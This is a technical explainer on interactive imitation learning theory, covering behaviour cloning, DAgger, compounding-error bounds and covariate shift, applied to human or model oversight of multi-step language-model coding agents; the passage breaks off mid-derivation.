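# What interactive imitation learning theory says about distribution shift in overseeing AI agents

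## The setting: an agent, an expert and the states the agent visits

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a teacher how to make a sequence of decisions, so nobody has to write down a reward for good behaviour. In the simplest version, the teacher's only job is to record some complete examples of the task. In interactive imitation learning, the teacher watches the system's own attempts and responds to them. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a tennis lesson, where the coach demonstrates the stroke but, because the skill is complex, must also watch the student try it and correct mistakes. Most of the work it surveys comes from robotics, where the teacher is usually a person and sometimes a planning program that needs a lot of computation.

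More recently, researchers have applied the same ideas to language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Overseeing such an agent is much like teaching it. A person or another model watches it work and steps in when it goes wrong. Both are difficult because the agent's earlier actions produce the situations it faces later. An overseer who has seen only good runs doesn't know how the agent behaves after a mistake, and the agent hasn't been taught to recover from one.

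### Policies, costs and visited states

The standard notation comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). A state $s$ is everything the agent's next action depends on. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action $a$ in each state, possibly with some randomness. The agent is one policy and the expert is another, $\pi^*$. Papers on language models tend to call them the student and the teacher. One run lasts $T$ steps, called the horizon. Each action has an immediate cost $C(s,a)$ between 0 and 1.

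Now run a policy many times and count how often each state turns up at step $t$. Those frequencies are $d_\pi^t$, and their average over the $T$ steps is the visited-state distribution, $d_\pi$. The total cost of a run, in expectation, is

$$J(\pi) = T \sum_{s} d_\pi(s)\, C_\pi(s),$$

where the sum runs over all states and $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of what the policy does in state $s$. In words, $J$ is the average cost per step, over the states the policy itself reaches, times the number of steps.

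The policy appears twice in that formula, once in the actions and once in the states. In ordinary supervised learning, the model affects only its outputs, so an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still gets the same next picture. A coding agent's actions, however, affect which states it visits next. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it opens the wrong file at step 10 in 40% of its 50-step runs and spends steps 11 to 50 of those runs there. States in the wrong file then make up 0.4 × 40/50, or 32%, of its visited-state distribution. An expert who never opens the wrong file never visits those states, so a record of the expert's runs contains no example of how to recover.

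Often nobody can observe the true cost $C$ while the agent is learning. Ross and colleagues have the agent minimise a loss instead, which can be as simple as 1 when the agent's action differs from the expert's and 0 when they agree. They then bound $J(\pi)$ relative to $J(\pi^*)$ for any cost function in the allowed range. They therefore judge the agent against the expert, and an agent that perfectly copies a mediocre expert has the same total cost as that expert.

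Agreement also needs a careful definition for language models, because two different shell commands may do the same job. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, train on the teacher's text token by token. A human overseer would more naturally count only the differences that matter as disagreement.

### Why a language-model agent's state is its history

For a robot arm, the state might be a list of joint angles and the position of a cup. For a language-model agent, Li and colleagues define the state at turn $t$ as $s_t = (x, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1})$, where $x$ is the task, $a_{1:t-1}$ are all the actions the agent has taken so far, and $o_{1:t-1}$ are all the observations it has received. An action can include written reasoning as well as a tool call.

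This is a fair description of how working agents operate. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that Codex CLI, OpenAI's local coding agent, appends the output of each tool call to the existing prompt and sends the result back to the model, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The exception is when the conversation grows past a set length and the software replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. From then on, the state is the shorter list plus whatever follows, and an overseer who reads the full transcript has information the agent no longer has.

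The state also includes the files on disk, because they determine what the tools return next. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats the state of a coding run as the codebase together with the entire history. Two runs with identical files can therefore be in different states, for example if only one of them went through ten failed edits.

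The difference in history can change what the agent does. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately easy task. The model had a dictionary that paired words with integers, received a word at each turn, and had to keep a running sum of the matching integers. The researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and it fell no less for larger models. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

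Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a narrower version on a small model with its reasoning mode off. The model had to number each record it processed, and it made no errors in 8,000 steps when its past answers were left unchanged. Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later.

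The effect of past errors on later actions therefore depends on the model, and the reasoning models now in common use may be much less prone to this failure. The definition of state doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because anything in the history can influence the next action. A mistake stays in the history even after the agent repairs the damage, so an agent that edits the wrong file and then reverts the edit has restored the codebase but is in a state that no clean expert run contains.

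### Demonstrations and labels on the agent's own runs

An offline demonstration records the states the expert reached during a run and what the expert did in each. Behaviour cloning is supervised training on these records, so all of its training states come from $d_{\pi^*}$.

In interactive imitation learning, the agent runs, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken there. DAgger, the best-known algorithm of this kind, repeats this process over many rounds and retrains the agent on all the data collected so far.

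The expert's label need not affect the run in which it is collected. In the purest form, the agent takes its own action, right or wrong, and the label goes into a dataset. Li and colleagues instead choose at random, at each turn, whether the teacher's action or the student's takes effect, and they record the teacher's action either way.

How much labelling this takes depends on what the expert is asked to label. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) distinguish between asking the expert to label every state in a run and asking for a label on just one state drawn from it. If a run has 50 steps, it takes 50 single-state requests to get as many labels as one whole-run request. They also expect labelling a state in the agent's run to take more effort than demonstrating one step. In coding, for example, a developer labelling step 37 of an agent's run has to read the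 first 36 steps, whereas she would already know where she was in the task if she were writing the patch herself.

### What the parts correspond to in oversight

The expert can be a developer reviewing an agent's work, a planner or a stronger model. In one run that Lauffer and colleagues describe, a weaker model fails to find a bug in its first 29 turns. A stronger model then takes over, finds the bug, writes and tests a patch, and submits it. An overseer may hold the role because of authority rather than skill. The basic theory uses the expert's action as the standard for the agent, whether or not that action is better than the agent's.

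What the overseer supplies also varies, and the three common forms carry different amounts of information.

| What the overseer supplies | Effect on the current run | What retraining can use |
|---|---|---|
| The right action, as a label | None, if the agent's own action goes ahead | An expert action for a state the agent reached |
| Approval or rejection of a proposed action | A rejected action does not run | A verdict on one action, with no replacement for it |
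| A takeover | The expert's actions replace the agent's | Expert actions, first on a state the agent reached and then on states the expert has helped to create |

Researchers call the first form corrective feedback and the second evaluative. The basic guarantees assume corrective feedback on the states the agent visits. A rejection gives the agent less information, since it rules out only one of very many actions. It is still useful when the expert can't name the right action. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that it lets the expert discard bad examples before they enter the training data.

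When an expert is free to intervene at any time, some of the methods discussed in *MILE* (2025), a paper on learning from interventions, treat a lack of intervention as an implicit signal about the agent's actions. This is a worry for oversight because the signal is the same whether the person approves or has stopped reading.

Feedback can also be used to improve the policy. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reviews driving research in which a human takes the controls to correct a mistake during the run, and the developers use that takeover to update the policy once the run is over. Without the update, the overseer may still rescue that run, but the policy stays the same and will go wrong just as often in later runs.

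The main guarantees of interactive imitation learning are about how the retrained policy performs when it acts by itself. They don't apply to a permission prompt whose answers nobody feeds back into training. An agent with an overseer who can stop it is formally a different policy from the agent alone. The pair has its own distribution of visited states, and it can have a good record even if the agent alone has a poor one.

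Language-model agents allow something in between, because a correction typed into the conversation becomes part of the state. When Serval placed a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs, without retraining. But the next run starts with a fresh history, so the correction is lost unless someone has added it to the agent's standing instructions.

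### Shift from the agent's actions and shift from the world

Covariate shift is the difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it encounters in use. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate the shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes from the shift that would have happened without it. Their example of the second kind is a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, because the system does not cause the snow.

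*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the self-inflicted kind with a self-driving car that learns from a human driver to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the car learns to predict the current action from the previous one. This works very well in the states the expert visited, so the recordings don't expose the weakness. On the road, when the car brakes once by mistake, it predicts from its own braking that it should brake again, and so it keeps braking.

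A coding agent meets both kinds of shift. It causes shift itself when it makes a wrong edit and then faces the confusing test failures that follow. Shift comes from outside when a repository uses an unfamiliar programming language or a library changed its interface last week. A rough way to tell the two apart is to give the expert the same task. If the expert's run also passes through states unlike anything in the training data, the task or the environment has changed. If only the agent's run looks unfamiliar, the agent's own actions caused the shift.

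The theory mainly addresses the shift that the agent causes. In the setting of Ross and colleagues, the environment stays the same between training and use, and only the policy changes. Corrections on the agent's runs therefore cover the mistakes it makes on the tasks it trained on, but there is no guarantee for new tasks unless someone keeps collecting corrections after the tasks change. The right answer can also change, which Krueger and colleagues call concept shift. For example, if a team bans a library it used to recommend, the old labels are wrong even in states the agent has visited often.

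### A running example

Suppose a coding agent fixes software bugs in runs of $T = 50$ steps, where one step is a round of reasoning, a tool call and its result. Lauffer and colleagues report runs of up to 80 turns on tasks of this type, so 50 is an ordinary length. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent has a 1% chance ($\epsilon = 0.01$) of departing from what the expert would do.

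The last number is the recovery cost, $\mu = 2$. Let $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the total cost from state $s$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ and the expert then handles every remaining step. The recovery cost is the smallest $\mu$ for which

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le \mu$$

holds for every action in every state the agent can reach. (Ross and colleagues write $u$ for it.) A value of 2 could mean one step wasted on a bad edit and one more to undo it. In the worst case the value is close to the number of steps left in the run. The recovery cost describes what the expert could salvage. An agent that has no idea how to undo its own mistakes can still work on a task where $\mu = 2$.

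Later sections change one of these numbers at a time. The 1% is incomplete unless we also specify the states it was measured on. A developer could get 1% on the expert's states, by comparing the agent with recordings of the expert, or on the agent's states, by letting the agent work and then having the expert label its runs.

On the first reading, an agent with an independent 1% chance of departing at each step stays on the expert's path for a whole run with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In the other 40% of runs it leaves the path, and the measurement doesn't cover what it does next. It could go wrong at every remaining step and still have a 1% error rate on the recordings. The extra loss can therefore grow with the square of the horizon when the error rate is measured on the expert's states, as *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed.

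## How small imitation errors compound over many steps

Ross and Bagnell put a ceiling on that extra loss. If the developer measures $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, and the expert always does the same thing in the same state, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

In the running example, the ceiling is $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$, out of a possible 50. So an agent that agrees with the expert on 99% of recorded steps could still waste half its steps on average when it works alone. An image classifier with the same error rate would average 0.5 mistakes per 50 images.

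### Where each factor of T comes from

If the agent and the expert start the same task, and the environment responds identically whenever they do the same thing, their runs are identical up to the first step at which they disagree. Until then, the agent is in states the expert also visits, so recordings of the expert are enough to work out how likely a disagreement is.

Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance of a disagreement at step $t$ of the expert's run. Since $\epsilon$ is the average of these chances over $T$ steps, they add up to $T\epsilon$. The chance of at least one disagreement in the run is at most that sum, which is 50% in the example. This gives one factor of $T$, because the agent has $T$ opportunities to leave the expert's path.

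The other factor of $T$ comes from the steps after the agent leaves the path, when $\epsilon$ no longer limits its errors. At worst, its loss is 1 on every step, or $T$ in total, while the expert's loss is at least 0. Since the agent leaves the path with probability at most $T\epsilon$ and then does at most $T$ worse than the expert, its expected extra loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, used essentially this argument, working at the same time as Ross and Bagnell. The original proof, which Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, reproduce in full, adds up the cost step by step instead. By step $t$ the agent has made a mistake with probability at most $\epsilon_1 + \dots + \epsilon_t$, and a mistake adds at most 1 to the cost of that step, so

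$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \le J(\pi^*) + T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The double sum is more informative than the final bound because it depends on when the mistakes happen. A mistake at step 1 can spoil all 50 steps, while one at step 50 can spoil only that step. With a 1% error rate at every step, the double sum is 12.75, about half the final bound.

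The proof requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. A developer who picks at random between two good fixes will often disagree with an agent that always picks the same one, though neither is wrong. For experts like this, Syed and Schapire's guarantee replaces $\epsilon$ with $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which raises the ceiling in the running example from 25 to 500, too high to be useful. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) restored the original form by redefining $\epsilon$ as the average distance between the agent's and the expert's action probabilities. That definition suits language models better, since they usually sample their actions.

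### A task that reaches the ceiling

Suppose the coding agent has to open one of two files at step 1. The expert always opens the right one and finishes at no cost. The agent opens the wrong one half the time, but if it starts correctly, it matches the expert at every later step. Its error rate on the expert's states is therefore 0.5/50, or 1%. No recording contains the wrong file, so suppose that once the agent opens it, the agent never recovers and incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 50 steps. Its expected cost is 0.5 × 50 = 25, which equals the ceiling.

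Ross and Bagnell's example has the same structure. As Ross and colleagues restate it, the agent's total cost is $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$, so a fraction $\epsilon T$ of its runs incur the maximum cost, $T$, and the rest cost the same as the expert's.

The same 1% can be much less harmful, depending on where the mistakes fall and what follows them:

| What a 1% error rate means | Extra cost, T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
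|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every state the agent reaches, and each mistake costs one step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% at each step on the expert's path, with no recovery | 0.5 | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| All mistakes at step 1, with no recovery | 1 | 25 | 100 |

Doubling the run from 50 to 100 steps doubles the extra cost in the top row and quadruples it in the bottom row. A run of $T$ steps can't cost more than $T$, and the bottom row's ceiling reaches that maximum at 100 steps, so the theorem adds no information about longer runs.

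An example that Ross and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen (2006) shows that quadratic growth doesn't require a permanent disaster. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate $\epsilon$. In use, it has to work from its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is then

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

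The formula applies to a sequence of two symbols in which one slip makes every later prediction wrong until another slip corrects it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps and 28.7 in 100. Over very long sequences, the share of wrong predictions approaches half, because by then the model is right only by chance.

Rajaraman and colleagues object that behaviour cloning would lose nothing on the tight example after a single demonstration. The expert always takes the same path, so one recording shows the right choice and the agent copies it. Ross and Bagnell assumed an agent with error rate $\epsilon$ and asked how much it could lose. Whether training would produce such an agent depends on what keeps its error rate above zero.

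### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by the error that remains when the agent has unlimited recordings of the expert. Unlimited data eliminates sampling error, so any remaining error must come from the agent's policy class, the set of policies its model can represent. If the class contains the expert's policy, the problem is realizable and the error can go to zero. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on which states the expert visits.

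| Regime | Policy class contains the expert? | Expert visits the states the agent reaches? | Extra cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not a separate condition | None |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though perhaps rarely | At most the smaller of $TC\mu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$ |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | Up to $T^2\epsilon$ |

Here $\mu$ is the recovery cost and $C$ measures coverage, meaning that no state is more than $C$ times as common in the agent's runs as in the expert's. If $C = 5$ in the running example, the bound falls from 25 to 50 × 5 × 2 × 0.01 = 5. Once $C$ reaches 25, the new bound is no lower than the original.

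In the Goldilocks regime, the data includes only a few examples of the expert showing how to recover. Spencer and colleagues' remedy, ALICE, runs the agent in a simulator to find which states it reaches, then gives the matching recorded steps more weight in training. If the weights are accurate enough, the performance gap between the agent and the expert grows linearly with $T$, without any new input from the expert. In the hard regime, there are no matching steps to reweight, so someone has to ask the expert for new input.

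Language-model agents are hard to place in this scheme. Their state includes the whole history, so taken literally, the expert covers the state after a mistake only if she made the same mistake, which points to the hard regime. But a good model treats similar histories alike, and may learn how to recover from a mistake by seeing examples that only resemble its own. Either way, a team that edits every false start out of its demonstrations removes the coverage that the Goldilocks regime depends on. Realizability is also uncertain, because a small model may be unable to represent a large model's policy, and no model can copy a developer whose decisions depend on a conversation it never saw.

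The yellow-light example, in which the car brakes because it has just braked, shows how a limited model can have a low error rate and still fail. Suppose a driver accelerates for 10 steps and then brakes for 40. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at step 11, an error rate of 2%. When it drives alone, it never starts braking and is wrong on all 40 remaining steps.

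De Haan and colleagues had blamed such failures on causal confusion, meaning that the policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that the failures are ordinary covariate shift. The learner in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, so with enough varied data and a rich enough policy class it would have learned the right rule. If they are right, more data and a better model may fix the problem, at least when nothing important is hidden from the agent.

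Spencer and colleagues also found that the field's standard benchmarks could hardly show compounding. They trained behaviour cloning on 25 expert runs for each of seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk, and averaged the results over seven random seeds. In nearly every task, the clone scored within the expert's margin of variation. On Walker2d, the expert averaged 5,496 points and the clone 5,349. Among the walking and running tasks, the clone fell furthest short on Ant, averaging 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, though scores there varied widely. They usually got reasonable results where earlier papers had reported poor ones for cloning, by training more carefully or choosing a different model. They concluded that the benchmarks were in the easy regime, so success on them is weak evidence that an agent can cope with its own mistakes.

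Errors do compound in tasks where they are harder to recover from. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple model that learned to steer in a racing game from recordings of a person's driving. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, which normally means that training has worked. It still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra recorded driving fixed this.

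Bagnell also suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can matter, rather than as the total number of decisions. If a failing test always led the coding agent back to the expert's path within five steps, its expected loss would be at most about 2.5 (0.5 departures × 5 steps).

### Do per-step error rates multiply?

People often use the same 1% error rate to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that long runs by AI agents must fail. They reason that if each step is right with probability 0.99, then all $N$ steps are right with probability $0.99^N$. This probability is 60% for the running example's 50 steps, falls below half at 69 steps, and is about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 steps.

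*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the two assumptions behind this calculation, that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct only if every step is. Neither follows from Ross and Bagnell's theorem. Their proof adds up the chances of a mistake at each step, which is valid even if the mistakes are related. It then allows for the possibility that the agent never recovers, but doesn't claim that this happens.

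The share of error-free runs depends heavily on whether mistakes are independent, even before accounting for recovery. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate per step on the expert's path, and each run has 50 steps. If all the mistakes fall in the same few runs, 99% of runs are error-free, but only 50% are if no two mistakes share a run. The 60% from multiplying per-step success rates assumes independence and falls between these extremes.

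*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests this directly, using chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks that an agent completes by calling software interfaces. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. Multiplying that rate over 20 steps predicts a pass rate of about 35% on 20-step chains, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on. The other proposed explanation is that an agent that handles the early part of a particular environment tends to handle the rest. The result is good evidence against predicting success on a chain by multiplying the pass rates of separate subtasks, though the grading makes it hard to say how far off that method is.

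There is an exact version of the formula. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the chance that a run has not failed by step $N$ as

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$, the hazard, is the chance of failing at step $t$ given that the run has not failed before. This holds for any agent. The popular argument sets $\lambda_t$ to the per-step error rate and keeps it constant, and both of those are empirical claims.

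Toby Ord proposed a careful form of the constant-hazard claim in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring task length by the time a human would need. A constant hazard implies that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found that the 80% length was four to six times shorter than the 50% length, which fits a hazard that falls as tasks get longer. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord later concluded that the hazard probably does decline.

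That conclusion may be premature too. If some tasks are harder than others, runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early, so the surviving runs are mostly on easy tasks. The average hazard then falls even if it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, but success rates across different tasks can't.

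A model's error rate can also change with how a task is divided. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into the smallest possible steps, so that each agent could concentrate on one. If errors are independent, a 50% chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per step. The result shows that long runs don't have to fail, but it depends on a task that people know how to divide this way.

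The evidence on whether agents recover from mistakes is mixed. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone.

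The same work models a run with separate rates for making an error, recovering from it, and the error turning into failure, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. A simplified version with only the first two rates shows why. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each good step, and every step until it recovers counts as lost. With no recovery, it loses 10.9 of 50 steps on average, as in the table above. With a 20% chance of recovering at each bad step, it loses 2.2, and doubling the run to 100 steps raises that only to 4.6.

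## Learning from corrections on the agent's own states

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to supply the examples of recovery that an expert's recordings lack. But retraining on corrections changes the agent, so it then reaches different states, which the labels from its old runs may not cover.

An earlier method, forward training, avoids this problem by training a separate policy for each step. The step-2 policy learns on the states that the step-1 policy reaches, the step-3 policy learns on the states those two reach, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on exactly the states it will meet. But a 50-step task needs 50 policies, trained in order, and the agent is incomplete until the last one is ready. DAgger instead trains a single policy and improves it over many rounds.

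### The algorithm

Write $\hat\pi_i$ for the agent in round $i$. DAgger then works as follows:

- Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
- In round $i$, form the acting policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
- Run $\pi_i$ on the task for $T$ steps, once or several times.
- For every state $s$ in those runs, get the expert's action $\pi^*(s)$ and add the pair to $\mathcal{D}$.
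- Train the next agent, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal{D}$.
- After $N$ rounds, return the agent that does best in validation.

The weight $\beta_i$ is the probability, applied independently at each step, that the expert's action takes effect instead of the agent's. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is ordinary demonstration and nobody has to supply a starting policy. After that, $\beta$ can shrink gradually, for example by half each round, or drop straight to zero. Ross and colleagues found that dropping it to zero often works best in practice. Shrinking it slowly can help because the first few agents are poor and, without the expert's actions mixed in, may fill the dataset with states that a better agent would never visit.

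For the coding agent that opens the wrong file in half its runs, the first round of data contains only the expert's runs, which never open that file. In the second round the agent opens it, and the developer labels what she would do there: close it and open the right one. By the third round the agent has trained on this correction. It also keeps training on the first round's labels, so it doesn't forget the rest of the task while it learns to recover.

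### Regret

The proof that this procedure works comes from online learning, a branch of machine-learning theory. An online learner makes a choice, sees the penalty for it, and chooses again. The theory doesn't assume that later rounds resemble earlier ones. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the subject with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, an opponent reveals a number, and the player's penalty is the squared difference.

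No strategy can keep the total low against an opponent who picks numbers at random. Orabona therefore uses regret, which is the player's total minus the total of the best single guess, chosen in hindsight and repeated every round. A strategy is no-regret if its average regret per round falls to zero, or below, as the number of rounds grows.

One good strategy is to guess the average of all the numbers so far. Its total regret after $N$ rounds is at most $4 + 4\ln N$, even if the opponent picks each number after seeing the guess. This bound averages about 0.22 per round over 100 rounds and 0.03 over 1,000. The strategy works because each new number moves the average less than the one before. It is an example of Follow-the-Leader, in which the player always makes the choice that would have been best so far.

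A player with low regret can still have a high loss. If the numbers alternate between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 in every round, and a no-regret player may do no better. DAgger's guarantee is therefore only as good as the best policy the agent could have learned.

### Why low regret produces a good agent

In DAgger, each choice is a whole policy and each round is a batch of runs. Retraining on all the data so far is Follow-the-Leader, because it picks the policy that would have matched the expert best in every round up to now. Ross and colleagues define the loss of a policy $\pi$ in round $i$ as

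$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

which is its average disagreement with the expert on the states from that round.

Suppose for now that the expert never acts. The states from round $i$ are then the ones that agent $\hat\pi_i$ reached, so $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is that agent's error rate on its own states, the quantity that recordings of the expert could not reveal. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the average loss, over all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy in hindsight, and let $\gamma_N$ be the average regret. Then

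$$\min_{i}\ \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The first inequality holds because the smallest number in a list is never above the average. The second is the definition of regret. Therefore, at least one agent in the sequence has an error rate of at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$ on the states it visits.

The argument doesn't require knowing in advance which states the final agent will visit. Each retraining may unpredictably change which states the agent visits, but online learning allows for an opponent who changes the problem every round.

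### From an error rate to a cost

To turn $\epsilon$, the agent's error rate on its own states, into a cost for the whole run, Ross and colleagues replace the expert with the agent one step at a time. For a 50-step run, this gives 51 versions. In version $t$, the agent takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest, so version 0 is the expert alone and version 50 is the agent alone.

Versions $t-1$ and $t$ differ at a single step. In both, the agent acts up to step $t-1$, so they reach the same states equally often. At step $t$, the expert acts in one version and the agent in the other, and the expert then finishes both runs. If the two choose the same action, the costs are equal. If they don't, the agent's action adds at most the recovery cost, $\mu$. Adding up all the swaps gives

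$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*)\big] \le \mu \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] = \mu T \epsilon.$$

In the running example, a swap adds at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 on average, so 50 swaps add at most 1, compared with a bound of 25 for behaviour cloning. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $\mu$ is close to $T$ and this advantage disappears. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) still uses this argument, giving a regret guarantee that depends on a recoverability parameter for the teacher.

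Both bounds use a 1% error rate, but the old one uses the rate on the expert's states and the new one uses the rate on the agent's own states. The earlier agent, which opens the wrong file half the time and never recovers, had a 1% error rate on the expert's states. On its own states, it is wrong at every step in half its runs, so the rate is 50%. The new bound is then 2 × 50 × 0.5 = 50, which is the maximum cost of any run. A developer who measures 1% on recordings therefore can't put that figure into the new formula.

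### How many rounds and how many runs

Putting the two parts together, Ross and colleagues show that after enough rounds the sequence contains an agent with

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T \epsilon_N + O(1).$$

The $O(1)$ term is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the run. "Enough" means a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, because the average regret $\gamma_N$ is also multiplied by $\mu T$.

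How fast the regret falls depends on the loss. Follow-the-Leader does well when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and each new round moves the lowest point of the running total only a little. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) bounds the total regret by $\tfrac{G^2}{2}(1+\ln N)$ in a standard case, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the loss. The table applies this bound to the running example with $G = 1$ and $\epsilon_N = 0.01$, and assumes unlimited runs in every round. The table includes a start-up term because the expert takes all the actions in round 1.

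| Rounds | Main term, μTε | Regret term | Start-up term | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.07 |

After 100 rounds, most of the bound comes from the "constant", so the guarantee approaches 1 only over very many rounds.

With a limited number of runs there is also sampling error. If each round has $m$ runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound on the error rate rises by no more than

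$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mN}}$$

for a loss between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon_N$ becomes the best policy's loss on the sampled runs. For 95% confidence, bringing this term down to 0.01 takes about 60,000 runs, or 3 million labels at 50 per run. Ross and colleagues expected that a finer analysis of strongly convex losses would need far fewer, with the number of runs growing roughly with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

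*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more favourable bound. If the policy class is finite and contains the expert's policy, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, DAgger's extra cost after $n$ runs is at most about $\mu T \ln|\Pi| / n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For a class of a million policies, roughly 1,400 runs bring the running example's extra cost down to 1, ignoring a constant factor. The bound is better because it assumes that a perfect imitator exists, so the errors can fall to zero.

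### When the expert acts part of the time

Any help from the expert changes which states get into the data. At a given $\beta$, the agent acts alone for all $T$ steps with probability $(1-\beta)^T$, and those runs are just what it would have produced by itself. Only the remaining runs can differ, and they make up at most a fraction $T\beta$ of the total. Ross and colleagues therefore bound the distance between the two state distributions, adding up the absolute difference in frequency over all states:

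$$\lVert d_{\pi_i} - d_{\hat\pi_i}\rVert_1 \le 2\big(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\big) \le 2T\beta_i.$$

The factor of 2 appears because frequency lost from some states is added to others, and the sum counts both changes. If the expert acts on one step in 1,000 in the running example, the distance is at most 0.1. The distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when $\beta$ is below $1/T$, which is 2% here. If the expert acts on 10% of steps, she acts at least once in 99.5% of runs, and the data could in principle contain almost no information about how the agent behaves alone.

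For a loss of at most 1, the resulting penalty on the error rate is

$$\frac{2}{N}\Big[n_\beta + T\sum_{i>n_\beta}\beta_i\Big],$$

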